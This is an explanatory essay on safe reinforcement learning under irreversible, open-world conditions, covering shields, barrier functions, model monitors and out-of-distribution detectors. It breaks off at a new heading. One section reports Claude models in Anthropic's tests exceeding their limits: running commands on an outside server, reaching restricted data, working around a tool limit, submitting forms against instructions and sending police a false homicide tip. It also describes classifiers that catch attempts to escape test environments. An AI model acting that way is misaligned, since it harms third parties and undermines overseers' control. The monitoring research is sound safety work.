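An agent can learn by trial and error only if it can recover from its errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a small example called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can find out which is which only by taking one. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, even though there are only two actions to try and the bad outcome isn't rare.

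Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions, one leading permanently to Heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 per step, and the other to Hell, where it gets 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it picks the first action with probability q. Its chance of ending up in Hell is 1 − q if the first action leads to Heaven and q if the second does, so in at least one of these cases the chance is a half or more. In that case, its expected loss over T steps is at least T/2. The loss grows with T because the agent never gets to choose again.

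Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory relies on assumptions that remove this problem. Some researchers periodically reset the agent to its starting point, and some assume that it can get from any state to any other. Others judge the agent only by how well it does from whatever state it has reached. By that standard, an agent trapped in a terrible state does perfectly if no action there is better than any other. The sample-complexity bounds also come from easier settings. Chen and colleagues let the learner sample any state-action pair at will, and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues let it restart after every attempt.

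A simulator provides such resets, but it protects the agent only from the kinds of ruin its designers built in, and Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment. Alternatively, the agent can get the crucial knowledge from people rather than from its own trials. They can tell it which actions are ruinous, give it a policy known to be safe, or provide a mentor it can ask.

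### A world that differs from the tests

Even if engineers had tried all 10²⁹ cells as often as they liked, with no lasting damage, they would have done so only with a box of normal weight. A much heavier box can occupy the same cells.

Let c stand for a hidden condition such as weight. If c varies independently of the state and action, the tests measure an average over the conditions that happened to be present:

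P_test(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c P_test(c) × P(s′ | s, a, c).

More trials make the estimate on the left more precise, but only for the mixture of conditions in the tests. If deployment has a different mixture, the estimate can be wrong for every situation-action pair at once, no matter how much data went into it.

If engineers added weight to the state and divided it into ten intervals, they would have ten times as many cells. Friction in the joints, wear on the gripper and the softness of the box would each multiply the number by ten again. Engineers also have to think of each variable before they can add it, and some are far from obvious. Hodge and colleagues mention a sensor mounting that degrades and lets in more vibration, and a software module that calculates temperatures in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.

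Conditions also change after release. Hodge and colleagues list faults, cyber-attacks and evolving user needs among the causes, and conclude that a safety case must include evidence that the system will keep operating safely throughout its life. Rueß and Burton describe how carmakers try to make their set of driving scenarios complete by collecting as many as possible from real and simulated vehicles around the world, but object that it is unclear how to tell when the collection is large enough.

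### Covering situations without trying them

Engineers can know something about a combination without trying it. The arm's policy worked well under training conditions after visiting almost none of its cells, because what it learned in some states also worked in others. Plaut and colleagues formalize this as an assumption called *local generalization*. The assumption is that knowledge carries over between similar states, but less reliably as the states become less similar.

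In testing, a similar assumption lets one trial provide evidence about many states. Suppose that some measure of safety, such as the firmness of the grip, changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. If the arm passes a trial with a margin m, it would also pass in every state within a distance of m/L. This reduces the number of trials needed, but the neighbourhoods they cover still have to fill a space of many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko for worlds that are smooth in this sense and where every error is recoverable. In n dimensions, the guaranteed bound on total shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). When n is 25, halving the bound on average shortfall takes 2⁵² times as many steps. Actual policies can do far better than this guarantee, but showing that they do requires other evidence.

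Similar states may also not lead to similar results. A difference of a millimetre can determine whether the gripper catches the box or misses it, and Rueß and Burton note that small changes to a neural network's input can lead to completely different outputs. Generalising between similar states does not help with hidden variables either, such as the weight of the box.

Engineers can also shrink the grid. If a frozen policy always chooses the same action in the same state, they need to check only that action, which leaves 10²⁵ cells. Three of the 25 numbers give the box's position relative to the gripper, which can be calculated from the positions of the box and gripper, so 10²² cells remain. Many of those describe impossible arrangements, such as a box halfway through the table, and others are mirror images of each other. At a million trials a second, a year is enough to cover about 13 independent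 numbers at ten intervals each, so engineers still need to shrink the grid much further. To do so, they also need to know which states the arm can reach. A knock from a passing elbow may cause a state that the policy never enters by itself, and a jammed control can make the arm carry out actions that the policy would not have chosen.

Against rarity, the best tool is a simulator that makes rare events common. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts from a distribution P₀ of traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles, together with a continuous measure of safety. The aim is to estimate the probability that this measure falls below a threshold. A standard technique for such problems is *importance sampling*. Testers draw scenarios x₁, …, xₙ from another distribution Q, in which dangerous ones are frequent, and correct for the exaggeration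 by weighting each failure:

p ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) × P₀(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Estimating a one-in-ten-million probability to within about 10% takes roughly a billion ordinary simulations. If Q makes the failure happen in one run out of ten, and every failure carries the same weight, about 900 are enough.

Importance sampling is usually harder to apply to real problems. Liu and Feng report that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests of this kind cover short stretches of driving with few other road users. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of P₀, the model of traffic. If P₀ underestimates how often drivers swerve without warning, the estimate will be wrong too, and an event that P₀ omits contributes nothing to the estimate, whatever sampling distribution Q the testers choose. Simulation therefore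 helps with rare events and irreversible mistakes, provided that someone has described the relevant part of the world correctly.

Formal verification replaces trials with a proof, and one proof can cover infinitely many states. Rueß and Burton use emergency braking as their running example, where the task is to show that braking from any state in a safe set leads only to states in that set. A simplified case shows how this works. A car at speed v is a distance d from a stationary obstacle and can slow down at a rate b. Call the state safe if d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the car has room to stop. After braking for a time t, while the car is still moving, the new speed and distance are

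v′ = v − bt and d′ = d − vt + bt²/2.

Substituting these gives d′ − v′²/(2b) = d − v²/(2b). The spare room stays the same, so a car that starts in the safe set remains there until it stops. We can prove this for every speed and distance, including rare ones, without crashing a car.

Proofs are much harder to obtain for complicated systems. Haider and colleagues observe that methods with strong guarantees work only in relatively low-dimensional problems. Engineers also have to state what they want to prove. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* describes a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that counts as correct depends on who else is at the junction and on whether the specification forbids it. The paper concludes that formally verifying a whole driverless car is infeasible because nobody can define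 correct behaviour well enough.

Even the braking proof depends on a braking rate, b, that may not match the real one. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but 200 metres on ice, where it might manage only 1. The algebra is valid in both cases, but the car has to find out during the drive which value of b applies. Some runtime monitors check whether a verified model still fits actual conditions.

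## Monitors that check written safety limits

Engineers can list a few things a driverless car must never do, even though they can't list everything it should do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of leaving the correct lane, running a red light and exceeding the speed limit. It leaves the rest to learning, such as how to arrive quickly while driving smoothly. A list like this suits an open world because it can name outcomes instead of causes. A rule against hitting obstacles covers even objects that no engineer has imagined, provided the sensors register them as obstacles.

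Alshiekh and colleagues call a rule a *safety specification* if every violation becomes irreversible at some moment. "The tank never holds less than 1 litre" is such a rule, and so is "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The vehicle eventually reaches its goal" isn't, because the vehicle might still arrive, however late it is. A robot that never moves therefore satisfies most lists of prohibitions, and only the reward provides an incentive to act.

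A list of written safety limits can be short. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games, fewer than two per game. Enforcing them produced the safest RL agents then available for those games. But a short list can also be wrong. For example, a rule against running red lights is wrong when a car has to run one to escape an out-of-control truck.

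### Checking the running trace

The simplest property monitor reads the *trace*, the record of what has happened so far, and keeps a little memory. For the delivery vehicle's limit of 20 time steps in an unsafe zone, a single counter is enough. For the valve, the monitor has to remember how long ago the setting last changed. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment":

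G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

The formula means that whenever a valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. Standard software can translate the formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state with each new observation and raises an alarm when it reaches its error state. This monitor needs no model of the world and works with any policy.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that monitors of this kind usually intervene only when the trace is about to break the rule, which may be too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to slow down long before the edge, while the trace still looks normal. A monitor that counts steps toward a limit of 20 can give a warning at step 15, but few dangers can be tracked with a counter.

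### Computing which actions keep a way out

A *shield* avoids this by working out beforehand which actions leave the agent able to obey the rule forever. For example, a robot on a warehouse floor with twelve cells can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. It must never enter the open stairwell at A4. A conveyor belt through A2 and A3 carries anything on it one cell to the right at every step, regardless of what the robot tries to do.

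| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | belt → | belt → | stairwell |
| B | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| C | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The calculation starts with W₀, every cell except the stairwell, and then repeatedly removes the cells that offer no safe move:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action leads from s only to cells in Wₖ}.

The first round removes A3, because every action there ends in the stairwell, and the second removes A2, because every action there leads to A3. A1 stays, since the robot can wait there or move down. Nothing changes after that, and the nine remaining cells form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if it is sure to end in that region, so it blocks moving right from A1 and moving up from B2, B3 or B4. A check that blocked only the final step into the stairwell would have let the robot onto the belt at A2, and it would then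 have ended up in the stairwell whatever it did.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the calculation as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows and the agent needs a response to every possibility. In their example of a 100-litre water tank, up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve has to keep each setting for three seconds. The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres with nothing flowing out. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces its rule in every environment that fits the model. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if one of those environments could then produce a violation.

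A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing unsafe choices. A shield that acts afterward also works with a frozen policy trained without one. An agent that trains with a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield corrects, so the shield has to stay on in deployment.

Shields partly avoid the explosion in state-action pairs, because the computation they need depends on the rule and on a simplified model that includes only what is relevant to the rule. The tank needs only 602 game states. For large environments, however, Könighofer and colleagues report long calculations and huge tables. An alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the agent is running, but the analysis is not guaranteed to finish before the agent has to act. Where chance makes perfect safety impossible, a *probabilistic shield* blocks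 actions whose probability of keeping the rule is too low.

### Barrier functions and trusted controllers

Speeds and distances vary continuously, and for them engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a quantity h that is zero or more in safe states and that the filter keeps from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where engineers choose the positive number α. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never drops below zero.

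For a car at speed v and distance d from a stationary obstacle, with braking rate b, a natural choice for h is the spare room d − v²/(2b). If the car accelerates at a rate a, then dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and α is 0.5 per second. At 65 metres from the obstacle, h is 40 and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 45 metres it has to brake at half strength, and at 25 metres at full strength.

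Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that computes barrier functions for RL agents, but it allows only affine functions, whose boundaries are straight lines or flat planes. These are easy to calculate but tend to be overcautious. If the car's top speed is 20 metres per second, the tightest straight-line rule through the origin is d ≥ 2.5v, which requires 50 metres at top speed, although the car can stop in 25.

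The *Simplex* arrangement uses a trusted backup controller and needs no list of safe actions. A switch hands over control before the learned controller can take the system beyond the point where the trusted one could still recover it. In a car, for example, the trusted controller might brake at full strength, while the learned one chooses an action every half second and accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the car could cover 10.4 metres in that half second and reach 21.5 metres per second, from which it needs another 28.9 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act while about 39 metres of clear road remain. Analysing one backup behaviour is easier for engineers than considering every possible response, but the arrangement counts a state as unrecoverable if only a swerve could prevent a crash. It also works only if stopping is safe.

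The designs need different things in advance:

| Design | Written limit | Model of the dynamics | Readings during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace check | a rule about events | none | whatever the rule mentions |
| Shield | a rule about events | everything that might happen next, in simplified form | the current simplified state |
| Barrier function | a boundary around the safe states | equations of motion | values such as speed and distance |
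| Simplex | a boundary around the safe states | one step under the learned controller, then the trusted one | enough for the switch and the trusted controller |

The heavy box causes problems in the last two columns. The arm's sensors measure the height of the box, so a trace check can detect a fall. To prevent the fall, a shield would need a model of when the grip slips, which depends on the box's unmeasured weight.

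### Ice on one cell

Now suppose the warehouse is a cold store and water has frozen on B3. A robot that moves onto the ice slides one cell further in the same direction. From C3, the robot chooses to go up. B3 belongs to the winning region, so the shield allows the move. The robot slides across B3 onto the belt at A3, and the belt carries it into the stairwell. The rule about the stairwell was correct and the robot took only permitted actions, but the model of the floor was wrong.

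The shield does not even become stricter after the slide. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, since the shield has to work only in worlds that fit the model. In their water-tank example, all such behaviour leads to a single "paradise state" from which the agent can never lose. A robot that moved from C3 to A3 in one step would likewise put the shield in a paradise state, and the shield would permit every action from then on.

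If engineers know about the ice on B3, they can add it to the model, and the new shield blocks only one more move, the upward move from C3. If they suspect ice but don't know where it is, they can model every move as one that might slide an extra cell. The shield then blocks upward moves from C2, C3 and C4, and a robot in C3 has to go round by the first column to reach the row above. Each further possibility in the model can lead the shield to block more moves, and a model in which anything might happen would leave no safe action.

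The barrier function fails in the same way. At a distance of 65 metres, it lets the car hold 20 metres per second, which is far too fast if ice cuts the braking rate from 8 to 1 metres per second squared.

### Checking whether the model still fits

The slide does leave evidence, because the model contains no way to get from C3 to A3 in one step. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built a learning method called *Justified Speculative Control* around such evidence. They start with a computer-checked proof that certain control choices keep a system safe if its physics follows given differential equations. A tool uses the proof to derive two formulas to evaluate during operation. The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof covers a proposed action. The *model monitor* tests whether the latest transition agrees with the equations. If the transition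 agrees, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from a speed of 20 metres per second should slow to 19.2 after a tenth of a second. On ice it would still be travelling at 19.9, and the model monitor would detect the mismatch. No one has to name ice beforehand, and a worn brake would fail the same check. In this respect the model monitor resembles an OOD detector, although it outputs a yes or no and most OOD detectors output a score. But the car has to brake before the monitor can detect the ice, just as the arm has to try lifting the heavy box.

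Fulton and Platzer prove that while the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They guarantee nothing after a mismatch between the model and an observed transition. They give the agent more freedom at that point because the model that sorted actions into safe and unsafe has just proved inaccurate, so its prohibitions may be mistaken too. The restrictions return as soon as a transition fits the model's equations again, although by then the agent may be in a state that the proof never covered.

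They tested Justified Speculative Control on a simulated car that has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was still avoidable. Q-learning, a standard RL method, crashed from 10,492 of them. With Justified Speculative Control, the proof kept the car from crashing from any of them, but the car lost the one ahead from 12,375 and followed it steadily from only 473. Q-learning did so from just 72, so it was a weak baseline.

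In another test, random jolts that were not in the model moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. Justified Speculative Control crashed from 5 starting states, and the ordinary learner crashed from 10,561. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent, after a mismatch, for moving back towards states that the model describes. With jolts at a probability of 50%, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34. The model's equations were correct again after each jolt. Lasting ice would be a harder test, because the model would stay wrong while the agent tried to recover.

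Later research explores ways to change the shield during operation. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with rules whose parameters can vary, and *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with repairing the specification itself while preserving *liveness*, meaning the agent can still complete its task. Engineers could also verify several models beforehand, such as one for dry roads and one for ice. The monitor would discard any model that the observations contradicted, and the agent would take only actions that were safe under all the remaining models. The proof would then require only one of the models to be right, but engineers would still have to anticipate conditions such as ice to include models for them.

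### Learning to predict violations

If nobody can write equations for the dynamics, a monitor can learn from past failures instead. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) still starts from a written limit, such as that a cart must stay on its track or a car must not hit another, but uses a program that learns the warning signs of a violation.

The program reads the agent's *Q-values*, its own estimates of the future reward from each available action. The researchers first ran a trained agent from random starting points and labelled each run safe or unsafe. They then grouped states with similar Q-values, treating states s₁ and s₂ as the same if

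⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d sets how coarse the groups are. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, learned which combinations of groups tend to occur in unsafe runs. In operation it updates the estimated probability of a violation at every step, and an alarm goes off when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

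In 1,000 new runs of the cart task, SMARLA predicted all 99 violations and raised 11 false alarms. For a car climbing out of a valley, it predicted all 132 violations and raised 2 false alarms. It did worse in simulated motorway driving, where it predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms were correct.

For each task, the test runs came from the same agent and simulator as the training runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues say they assume that the Q-value patterns in unsafe training runs will reappear in operation. For states that belong to none of the known groups, they considered stopping the agent but chose to ignore the state, because their tests contained few such states and the predictions remained accurate. In an open world, though, an unfamiliar state may be the only sign that something has changed. Q-values also don't reflect what the agent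 cannot detect, such as the weight of the arm's box.

The method also needs many failures to learn from. The three forests had 215, 279 and 222 unsafe runs. Very rare failures would rarely provide that many examples, and a simulator can add more only from the parts of the world that someone has described.

### Written rules for language-model agents

Some agents consist of a language model, trained partly by RL, that carries out office tasks by running commands, browsing websites and filling in forms. No equations describe how a website will respond. On the other hand, software can log every command and click, so a trace check has plenty to read. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define when such a record complies with written rules. Let Π be the permitted actions, Σ the permitted subject areas, Φ the safety rules and Γ the regulations.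 The record complies if at every step i

aᵢ ∈ Π, domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, and every rule in Φ and Γ holds.

In one example, an agent that looks for money laundering is allowed to flag a transaction, file two kinds of report or refer a case to someone else. It is not allowed to approve loans, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

A list of permitted actions is stricter than a list of forbidden ones, because it also rules out whatever nobody thought of. A permitted list works well for an agent with four narrow tasks. An agent that does general work on the web needs permission to click and type, but whether a click does harm depends on the page.

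Tuan and Sanyal use their definition to generate tests before deployment. These tests covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented user types, so even the better set missed more than half. They also describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank where an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The requirement to check the list was sound, but a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, so the agent compared the wrong text and missed two matches. For enforcement during operation, they cite a Microsoft toolkit that takes less than a millisecond, but that figure doesn't measure how many violations the toolkit catches.

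Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents doing things that no one had listed in advance. In tests and internal work, the company's Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted real forms, reached restricted data and worked around a limit on one of their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

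The model used one of the forms to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* adds that they barred submitting anything destructive. A program checking the record against these rules would have found no login, but would then have had to classify the false tip as destructive or not. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and the company discovered it on 28 September.

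In a different test, reported by Search Engine Journal, the instructions did name the unwanted outcome by telling the model to stop before the final submission. The model still submitted the form several times, apparently assuming that another confirmation page would follow. A separate monitor could have blocked the submission, but only if it could identify which click would send the form.

Anthropic already had a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. After the newly reported cases, the company added further automatic detection. In a retest on those cases, the new safeguards blocked every one, according to iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как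 ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). By then the engineers knew what each case looked like, so the result is a poor guide to how the safeguards would handle a kind of action that has not occurred yet.

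## How detectors recognise unfamiliar situations

A property monitor can check only the properties someone has specified. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead uses recordings of normal operation and scores how far each new moment departs from them. The score may be based on single states, predictions or patterns over time, and this choice largely determines which changes the detector can pick up.

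### The common recipe

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, give a procedure for a frozen policy that most detectors follow with small variations:

1. Run the policy under training conditions and record *clean* trajectories, meaning ones without any fault. Set some of them aside.
2. Fit a model of normal behaviour to the rest.
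3. Score the trajectories set aside, and choose a threshold that few or none of their scores exceed.
4. In operation, score every new step and raise an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

This method needs no examples of faults, so it suits unknown events. The recordings have to be free of faults, because the model will treat any fault in them as normal. The threshold has to come from separate trajectories because a model fits its training data better than other data. A threshold based on the training data would be too low and would cause false alarms.

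Engineers also have to decide how many false alarms to accept. If they set the threshold so that 95% of the clean scores fall below it, one clean step in 20 will raise an alarm. At 25 decisions a second, the robot arm would average more than one false alarm per second. A threshold at the highest clean score would prevent nearly all of these but would also miss weaker anomalies.

### Why image detectors do not carry over

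An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as types of animal. The list makes it fairly clear what counts as unfamiliar, namely a picture of something that isn't on it. Low probabilities for every label are a simple warning sign that the picture may show something new.

Haider and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, many different policies can be equally good in the same situation, so there is no single correct action. They therefore define out-of-distribution (OOD) data by the process that produces it, and count a step as OOD if it comes from an environment whose dynamics differ from those of training. How large the difference must be remains open. In their tests, they expected an alarm only when a change was severe enough to hurt the policy.

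The other difference is that an agent's action affects the next state, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next picture. A state can therefore be ordinary in itself but a strange result of the action before it. If a moon lander fires its main engine and keeps accelerating downwards, its height, speed and tilt may all be within their usual ranges, and only their combination with the action is odd. The recordings also reflect one policy's behaviour. If engineers retrain the policy, it may take routes that the old one never took, so they may need to refit the detector even though the world has stayed the same.

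### Distance from known states

The simplest detectors ask how far the current state lies from the recorded ones. Straight-line distance depends on the choice of units, and the *Mahalanobis distance*, which dates from 1936, corrects for this. If μ is the average recorded state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together, the score of a state x is

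z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For a single number, z is the square of its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. For several numbers, z also accounts for how they normally vary together. Suppose the heights of the arm's gripper and the box usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their averages, z is 4.2. If the gripper is two above and the box two below, z is 80, even though each height alone is as unusual as before. This could happen if the box has slipped out of the gripper.

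The formula assumes that the clean states form a single cloud, roughly elliptical in shape. *Kernel density estimation* drops this assumption. It places a small hump K of width h on each of the n recorded states and adds the humps up. For states made of d numbers, this gives

p(x) = (1/(nhᵈ)) × Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h), with the score z = −log p(x).

A state far from all the humps has a low density and therefore a high score. This method can fit clean data of any shape, but it works less well as d grows, because the recorded states become sparse. Another option is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a state and then tries to reconstruct it. Its score is the squared reconstruction error. This assumes that the network will poorly reconstruct states unlike those it was trained on, but some networks reconstruct abnormal states quite well.

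When these detectors score one state at a time, they cannot register a fault that leaves every single state plausible.

### Disagreement among an ensemble

The first practical OOD detector made for RL, according to Nasvytis and colleagues, used the agent's own estimates. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it UBOOD. They gave the agent's network ten separate outputs, each estimating the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The score is the variance of the K estimates around their average Q̄:

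U(s, a) = (1/K) × Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))².

Training brings the estimates close together where there is plenty of experience, but elsewhere they tend to stay scattered. For example, estimates of 49, 50 and 51 have a variance of 0.67, while estimates of 20, 50 and 80 have the same average but a variance of 600.

The variance is meant to capture only *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could remove, and not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which would remain however much data was collected. Sedlmeier and colleagues explain the difference with cars on a motorway. An observer who doesn't measure a car's speed can't predict how far it will travel in a minute, however many cars they have watched, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. If they do measure speed but have only seen cars travelling at one speed, their uncertainty about faster cars is epistemic, because watching faster cars would reduce it.

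UBOOD set its threshold at the average training score plus one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of the training data would exceed it. In a small maze whose start and goal positions moved after training, the ensembles achieved F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.96. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that trigger an alarm, and 1 is perfect. A substitute that needs less computation, called *dropout*, switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its answers vary. Dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74 in the same maze, and larger changes to the positions did not reliably produce higher scores.

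Later tests were less consistent. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered the physics of two balancing tasks and measured *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. An ensemble reached 0.993 on a cart whose pole had been made four times as long. On a swinging pendulum, the ensemble scored at most 0.619 for any change, and dropout did better.

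Disagreement also does not measure what happens after the action. When the arm fails to lift the heavy box, the score rises only if the arm ends up in states it rarely visited in training.

### Errors in predicting the next state

Prediction-error detectors learn a dynamics model from the clean trajectories, predict each new state and compare the prediction with the actual result. They resemble Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, except that their model is learned from data. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) used a network that predicted upcoming states from earlier ones. Haider and colleagues' 2023 detector, PEDM ("probabilistic ensemble dynamics model"), also takes the agent's action into account.

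PEDM trains five networks on different random samples of the clean data. Given a state and an action, each network predicts an average and a variance for every number in the next state. PEDM then draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all. The error of a predicted state ŝ, when the actual next state is s and both contain n numbers, is

d(ŝ, s) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)².

The detector must combine the 1,000 errors into one score. Haider and colleagues note that how they are combined affects the detector's sensitivity, and later benchmarks use the smallest error as the score.

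For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose the state consists only of the heights of the gripper and the box, and there are three predictions instead of a thousand. Both heights start at 10 centimetres, and the arm tries to lift the box. At the next step, the actual heights are 11.0 and 10.9 centimetres with a normal box, or 10.4 and 10.1 centimetres with the heavy box, which strains the arm.

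| Predicted heights (gripper, box) | Error with normal box | Error with heavy box |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0, 11.0 | 0.005 | 0.585 |
| 10.8, 10.9 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| 11.1, 10.8 | 0.010 | 0.490 |

For example, the second prediction misses the heavy-box result by 0.4 for the gripper and 0.8 for the box, so its error is (0.16 + 0.64)/2 = 0.4. The smallest errors are 0.005 with the normal box and 0.4 with the heavy one. If no score on the held-out clean data exceeded 0.03, the heavy box triggers an alarm at this step.

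Taking the smallest error makes the detector less likely to flag an event, because one accurate prediction among 1,000 keeps the score low. This helps it avoid flagging ordinary randomness. If a lift normally ends anywhere between 10.5 and 11.5 centimetres, the predictions spread over that range and one of them will probably land near the actual result. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also learns a model of transitions and adds statistical guarantees using conformal prediction.

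### Patterns over several steps

Noise that is correlated over time, such as the effect of dust on a lens, can distort every reading a little without making any single step look wrong. Nasvytis and colleagues simulated it with a value Y that carries over from step to step:

Yₜ = 0.95 × Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ε is fresh random noise. Their test runs contained ordinary noise from the start. At a random moment they made it correlated over time but kept its strength the same, so a detector could not succeed just by registering more noise. When the noise affected the agent's observations, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59.

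DEXTER, a detector that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes 794 features from the last ten readings of each number in the state. These include the highest value, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An *isolation forest* then turns the features into a score. The forest is a set of random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the clean data at random values. A typical point takes many splits to isolate because it has many close neighbours, while an unusual point takes few. DEXTER uses one forest for each number in the state and averages their scores.

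On the cart-and-pole task with strong noise that carried over from one step to the next, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.60 for PEDM. PEDM did better on sudden, severe changes, reaching 1.0 against DEXTER's 0.56 when a strong outside force pushed the cart. Nasvytis and colleagues concluded that combining the two might work best.

Small deviations can also add up over time. *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from 1954 that keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their clean average. If Aₜ is the score at step t and Ā the clean average, then

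Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

The running total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later change. Suppose clean scores average 0.40 and never exceed 0.60, and a fault raises every score by 0.05. A threshold of 0.65 for single scores would never trigger. But the running total grows by 0.05 a step on average and passes a threshold of 1 after about 20 steps. Many versions subtract slightly more at each step to stop chance fluctuations from accumulating.

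DEXTER+C applies this rule to DEXTER's scores. Designers set its threshold using the highest total reached in each held-out clean run, for example so that only 1% of clean runs would raise an alarm. A false-alarm target per run is easier to interpret than one per step, but it applies only to runs of similar length.

DEXTER's 794 features are slow to compute, and *DEEDEE* (2025) replaced them with two. For each number in the state, its detector takes the average of the last w readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading x_w is to the earlier ones:

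k = s × exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x_w − xᵢ)².

Here s and σ are settings. Suppose w is 10, s is 1.5 and σ² is 10. If all the readings are 5, the average is 5 and k is 1.5. If the latest reading jumps to 6, the average rises only to 5.1, but k drops to 0.61. If all ten readings have drifted to 5.5, k is 1.5 again, but the average is now 5.5. The two features therefore cover both sudden and gradual changes, and isolation forests turn them into a score, as in DEXTER.

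In 24 tests with noise that was correlated over time, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 and tied in one. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. But PEDM, which uses prediction error, still works better in some cases. When a simulated arm reached for a target under five kinds of severe disturbance, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on four of them, while DEEDEE never exceeded 0.72.

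### Nine faults in a moon lander

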